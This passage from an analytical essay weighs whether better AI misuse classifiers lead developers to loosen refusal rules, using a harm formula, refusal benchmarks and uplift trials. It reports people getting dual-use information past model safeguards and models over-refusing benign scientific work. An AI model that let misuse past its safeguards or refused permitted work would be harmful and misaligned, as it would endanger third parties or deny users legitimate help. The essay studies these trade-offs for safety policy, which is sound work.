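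**User complaints** probably influenced the specialised models for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates. But complaints about Opus 4.7 in April didn't prevent an even broader filter on Fable 5 in June. And when complaints led Anthropic to make Fable 5's hidden safeguard visible, the company warned that users might see more false positives, according to Fortune (2026). Users mostly notice false positives, but much of the outcry over Grok was about misuse that got through and harmed the people in the images. That outcry led to stricter rules.

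Politics is a plausible cause of looser rules on political speech. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Axios that Meta's change was a "blatant ideological play" to win over the Trump administration. Meta said it was correcting a left-wing bias, which is compatible with that motive. Critics suspected a similar motive behind OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec. But politics doesn't explain Gemini's suggestive fiction, and in Grok's case governments pushed for stricter rules.

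The models' growing capability best explains the stricter rules on hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI both give it as their reason, and they tightened the rules where their models had become most dangerous. It would also explain why many of the looser rules concern politics and fiction, where a more capable model adds less danger. Grok is the obvious exception, since its ability to edit photographs realistically made it harmful, yet xAI restricted it only after the harm had become a scandal.

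I suspect that model capability influences when developers tighten their rules more than classifier quality does, and that demand from users and customers has more influence on when they loosen them. A better classifier may then affect how far they feel able to go. GPT-5 and Fable are the best evidence for this effect of classifiers, because their developers made the connection themselves.

### How little sixteen cases can prove

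Developers became more permissive in 4 of the 10 cases with a better safeguard and in 4 of the 6 without one. In these cases, developers loosened their rules less often when they had a better safeguard. But if safeguards made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about 61% of the time.

Even a large effect would be hard to detect in a sample this small. If a better safeguard raised the chance of a looser rule from 40% to 60%, researchers would need about 100 independent cases with a better safeguard and 100 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

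These sixteen cases aren't independent either. Eleven come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and several involve the same product a few months apart. They also attracted attention because something changed or went wrong. Releases where neither the safeguards nor the rules changed belong in the lower right cell, but they rarely make the news, so the count in that cell is probably far too low. A proper test would start with a complete list of each developer's releases and classify every one.

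## How net risk could be judged

A complete list of releases could show whether better safeguards lead developers to loosen their rules, but not whether the public ends up safer. That depends on net risk, which is the change in total expected harm from the combined effect of better safeguards, looser rules, more use and greater capability. A simple formula shows which numbers an outsider would need to estimate net risk. Developers publish few of these numbers, and small errors in them can make an increase in risk look like a decrease.

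### A sum over types of content

Sort malicious requests by the type of content they seek. The expected harm from an assistant is then

H = Σ n · p · u · s

The sum runs over the types of content, and for each type:

- n is the number of malicious requests;
- p is the chance that a request gets useful content past every safeguard;
- u is the added chance of harm, compared with what the person could have done using other sources;
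- s is the severity of the harm.

The added chance u is usually the hardest to estimate. Someone who could have found the same instructions in a library gains little from an assistant. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls this added risk "marginal risk". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by subtracting the risk without an assistant from the risk with one. It also grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as a model without safeguards would give). With grades like these, p can count a partial answer as partial help.

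Each kind of change affects different terms:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Better classifier | Lowers p for prohibited content, unless the developer spends the whole gain on fewer false positives |
| Looser rule | Raises p towards 1 for newly permitted content, and may raise n by attracting more requests |
| More users | Raises n |
| Greater capability | Raises u, and sometimes s |

Suppose that in some period an assistant receives 100 malicious requests for help with weapons (type A) and 1,000 for help with petty fraud (type B). Each successful request has a harm weight, u times s, of 100 for A and 1 for B. All these numbers are invented.

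| Scenario | Harm from A | Harm from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, 16% of both types get through | 1,600 | 160 | 1,760 |
| Better classifier, same rules, 7% of both get through | 700 | 70 | 770 |
| Better classifier, B permitted | 700 | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| The same, but B has a weight of 2 | 700 | 2,000 | 2,700 |
| B has a weight of 1, but capability doubles u for A | 1,400 | 1,000 | 2,400 |

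With B permitted, total harm falls slightly, from 1,760 to 1,700. The better classifier would have cut it by 990 under the old rules, so permitting B cancels 94% of that reduction. If B has a weight of 2, harm rises from 1,920 to 2,700. The break-even weight is about 1.07, and nobody can estimate the harm from fraud tips that precisely. A 4% increase in malicious requests would also cancel the fall from 1,760 to 1,700.

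Multiplying averages can mislead when the most dangerous users are also the best at getting past safeguards. Suppose 10 of the 100 requests for A come from skilled people and each have a weight of 550, while the other 90 each have a weight of 50. The average weight is still 100. If 7 of the skilled requests and 9 of the others get through, the overall rate is still 16%. But the harm from A is now 7 × 550 + 9 × 50 = 4,300, compared with 1,600 in the table.

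Clymer and colleagues address part of this problem by measuring how much effort misuse takes. In their hypothetical example, a developer hires testers to get around its safeguards and records how many harmful requests each tester gets fulfilled in a given time. The developer then combines the results with an estimate of how long a novice would keep trying. Skilled groups would need a separate estimate, because this model covers only novices with less than $30,000.

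### What refusal benchmarks measure

Most published benchmarks give a rough estimate of p, for prompts that researchers wrote or collected. The better ones also test harmless prompts.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 openly available models, most of them old by 2026, refused benign prompts and how often they gave harmful answers. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). One small DeepSeek model refused 0.3% of benign prompts but answered 30% of toxic ones harmfully. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of benign prompts and still gave harmful answers to 12% of toxic ones. A small Qwen model stayed below 1% on both.

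*OR-Bench* had earlier found a strong correlation across 32 models between blocking toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones. So the trade-off is common but avoidable. Al Hasan and Biswas also had two language models judge the answers. Their ratings agreed well on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful answers, which matter more for net risk.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 47 protein-design tasks. Each task has three versions that differ only in the target protein, which ranges from a harmless human protein to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The paper measures whether models refuse the right prompts using Youden's J, the rate of correct refusals minus the rate of wrong ones. Grok 4.20 had the best J, 0.79, though six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7's J was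 65% lower than its predecessors', and it was no better at detecting dual-use prompts, so its extra refusals were mainly of less risky work.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 prompts that a model should refuse for the general public and 144 that it should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the dangerous prompts (96.4%) but answered only 76.3% of the benign ones. Most other models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but their refusal rates on the dangerous ones went as low as 5.6%.

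The researchers also tested four models again in July, weeks after the first run:

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, first run | Dangerous prompts refused, July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

All four models answered benign prompts about as often as before. At least on these prompts, ordinary users lost almost nothing when Gemini became stricter and gained almost nothing when Grok and GPT-5.5 became more permissive. The model names stayed the same despite these changes, so a safety score needs to be reported with the test date as well as the model name.

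A fixed benchmark is useful for studying rule changes because its definition of a correct refusal stays the same when a developer rewrites the policy. But Marshall and colleagues record only whether a model refuses, and they send single, undisguised messages in English, so they don't test jailbreaks or long conversations. An average can also hide a serious gap, as most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one dangerous theme, which the researchers keep secret.

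### Two models under two policies

To separate a better model from a looser rule, a developer could run its old and new systems on the same prompts and score both under both policies. In the invented example, B is prohibited under the old policy and permitted under the new one:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Misses under the old policy | 176 of 1,100 (16%) | 1,007 of 1,100 (92%) |
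| Misses under the new policy | 16 of 100 (16%) | 7 of 100 (7%) |
| Expected harm | 1,760 | 1,700 |

Expected harm hardly changed, because the new misses under the old policy are numerous but mild. Yet a developer that published only the middle row could claim to have more than halved its miss rate, and a critic with only the top row could claim that the developer's safeguards had collapsed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with new runs of older models. It warns readers not to compare its scores with those in earlier system cards, because policies, graders and test data have changed since. Judging net risk would also require Astra's score under the older policies, which the card does not give.

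Even a fresh run of the tests can favour the new model. OpenAI generated its fixed set of jailbreaks using automated attackers instructed to beat past GPT models, and it acknowledges that this lowers the older models' scores. Half the prompts came from an attacker OpenAI hadn't used in training, which is good evidence that Astra's resistance generalises, but the older models are still at a disadvantage. OpenAI also ran these tests without its production classifiers, so they cover only one layer of protection.

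Even with scores under both policies, a grader still needs to judge the severity of each answer, and should do so without seeing either policy. The grader should also assess answers that the policy permits, which OpenAI's severity results for GPT-5 left out.

### Misses in real traffic

To find out how many harmful requests get through in practice, a developer has to review conversations that its classifier let through at the threshold used in deployment, because test prompts can't measure this. Random checks are inefficient because misses are rare. If 16 harmful conversations get through per million, reviewers would have to read about 190,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

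They could instead read more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold, and correct for this oversampling when they calculate the total. This finds borderline misses efficiently but not well-disguised ones, which may have very low scores.

The method ecologists use to estimate how many animals live in a forest could also help estimate how much misuse a classifier misses. Suppose a slower classifier later finds 60 of these misses, human investigators separately find 40, and 24 are on both lists. The investigators have then found 24 of the slower classifier's 60, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all misses, the total is about 100, including 24 that neither method found. The estimate will be too low if both methods overlook the same disguises, as they probably would.

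The number of malicious requests, n, is also hard to estimate. A toxicologist and a poisoner can send the same question, so the number of prohibited requests doesn't show how many are malicious. OpenAI also expects some attackers to combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products, so it assesses cyber risk for whole campaigns. And n can change after the rules change, because people are more likely to ask if they know an assistant will answer.

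Incident records measure harm directly, but only when someone notices it and traces it to an assistant. They worked fairly well for Grok's sexualised images, which were public, but they work less well for fraud, because a victim may never learn whether the thief used an assistant to write his messages. In the Raine case, a policy change overlapped with a teenager's worsening crisis, so it is hard to tell whether the change contributed to it.

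A clean record is weak evidence that a looser rule won't lead to a rare disaster. If the rule created a 5% chance of a catastrophe each year, there would still be a 77% chance of five years passing without one (0.95⁵).

### Trials of what people can do

Uplift trials are meant to measure u by comparing people who have an AI assistant with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All worked without human guidance and chose their own materials.

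The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better in other ways. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), though this could be chance, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have anything from a modestly harmful to a very helpful effect on success.

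So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the main result is compatible with a rate from about 2% to 17% with AI.

Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to check. On the other hand, the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which would stop many real novices. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so filtering can't explain the small effect, and the trial doesn't show how well such filters work.

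*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. With AI, they were about 4.2 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Only ten people did the written tasks, and everyone knew whether they had AI, but the effect is too large to dismiss.

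The two results are compatible if the main obstacle in a laboratory is manual skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. If manual skill is the main obstacle, improving a model's written answers adds less to the chance of a biological attack than test scores would suggest. This reasoning applies less to cybersecurity, where the model can often do the work itself.

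Zhang, Knight and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The figure suggests p was high in 2025, but it isn't a miss rate, because the developers' policies may have permitted much of that information.

### What refusals cost, and where people go instead

The formula includes only harm, but a full comparison would also include the benefit of answering legitimate requests that an assistant used to refuse. That benefit can be larger than the annoyance of one lost answer. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model runs a chain of research steps, one refusal stops the whole chain. They cite a test in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task.

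A developer can weigh wrongful blocks against misses by estimating how many wrongful blocks it avoids for each extra miss. In the invented classifier example from the first section, raising the new classifier's threshold from 2 to 3 avoids blocking about 21,000 benign requests per million and lets through about 14 additional harmful ones, a ratio of roughly 1,500 to one. If a wrongful block costs the user a dollar on average, the higher threshold is worthwhile only if an extra miss does less than $1,500 of expected harm. That may well be true of petty fraud but is very unlikely to be true of weapons. Marshall and colleagues list how much over-refusal actually harms scientists among the questions they still want to study.

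Refusals also prevent less harm if people go to another assistant. In the *BioTIER* tests, the most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Someone refused by Claude could therefore usually get some kind of answer elsewhere without a jailbreak. The tests don't show how many people switch, or whether the other answers are any good.

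The quality of the answers that refused users get from other models matters because more permissive models tend to be less capable. If 30 of every 100 malicious users whom an assistant refuses switch to a model that is half as useful to them, the refusals still prevent 85% of the harm. That share would be much lower if most users switched or if the permissive models became as capable as the assistant.

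A developer might conclude that its own refusals achieve little and loosen them. But if every developer reasons this way, each can use the others' permissiveness to justify its own. Marshall and colleagues therefore argue for a common minimum standard, because an attacker gains nothing by trying another model if every model refuses.

### Can offsetting be the right choice?

A driver who speeds up because he has an airbag benefits by getting home sooner, and looser refusal policies can also bring benefits. A rule that made sense with a poor classifier may be too strict with a good one, because the developer can now permit useful work and still catch most of the dangerous requests that resemble it. If the newly permitted answers do more good than harm, people are better off overall, even though the developer has given up part of the safety gain.

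The usual reply is that users get answers and developers get revenue, while the harm from a weapon or a break-in falls on people who never agreed to the risk. In the invented example, permitting B raises the harm to fraud victims from 160 to 1,000, and the fall in harm from weapons doesn't compensate them.

Rare, severe harms make this worse, because a developer can be right most of the time and still raise expected harm. Suppose there is an 80% chance that B has a weight of 0.5 and a 20% chance that it has a weight of 5. Permitting B along with the better classifier then has these effects:

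| Weight of B | Probability | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 1,680 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 20% | 2,400 | 5,700 |
| Average | | 1,824 | 2,100 |

The change will seem successful to the developer in hindsight four times out of five, but on average it does harm. The developer also chooses the estimates and has a financial reason to prefer low ones.

Refusals can harm third parties too. When an assistant refuses to help a security engineer, the people whose data she protects are less safe. Vaccine research helps people who will never use an AI model. So the case for offsetting is stronger in defensive security and medicine, where many of the benefits reach the same public that bears the risk. It is weaker for content that mainly pleases the person who asked for it but can seriously hurt someone else.

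The answer also depends on what one compares the new system with, as it did for Altman's promise to relax ChatGPT's restrictions. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that has to keep risk below a fixed limit. Such a limit prevents risk from gradually rising to a dangerous level, but it also lets the developer give up safety gains until risk reaches the limit. With a limit of 2,000 in the invented example, totals of 770 and 1,700 would both be acceptable.

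Comparing the new system with the old one has a similar weakness, because it counts the classifier's improvement as a benefit of the looser rule. A fair comparison uses the better classifier under the old rules as the baseline. The question is then whether permitting B does enough good to justify the 930 units of harm it adds.

### The smallest useful set of disclosures

Developers have good reasons to keep some of these numbers private. An exact miss rate could help attackers, and the number of people asking about weapons is sensitive. But the direction of a change depends only on ratios. If f is a content type's share of the old harm, and r is the factor by which n · p · u · s has changed for that type, then

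new harm ÷ old harm = Σ f · r

In the invented example, A accounts for 91% of the old harm and is multiplied by 7/16, or 0.44. B accounts for 9% and is multiplied by 1/0.16, or 6.25. The new total is 0.40 + 0.57 = 0.97 of the old harm, a fall of about 3%.

Existing reporting proposals cover some of the information needed to estimate r. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends shared benchmarks with results for each category of biological risk, false-positive rates on benign prompts, and separate reports for each way of deploying a model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard called STREAM for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology.

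To judge a particular rule change, outsiders would need four things from the developer:

- the old and new rules for each type of content it changed;
- how often the old and new systems answer the same harmful and benign prompts, with every safeguard running as deployed and a severity grade for every answer;
- the factor by which malicious requests of each type rose or fell after the change, including an estimate of those the classifier missed;
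- the factor by which the new model increases the added chance of harm for each type, based on capability tests or trials.

The developer wouldn't have to publish how severe it thinks each harm is, because readers could use their own estimates. In the example, the change reduces total harm only if weapons accounted for more than about 90% of the harm beforehand. Readers could still disagree about that share, but they would know it was the point in dispute.
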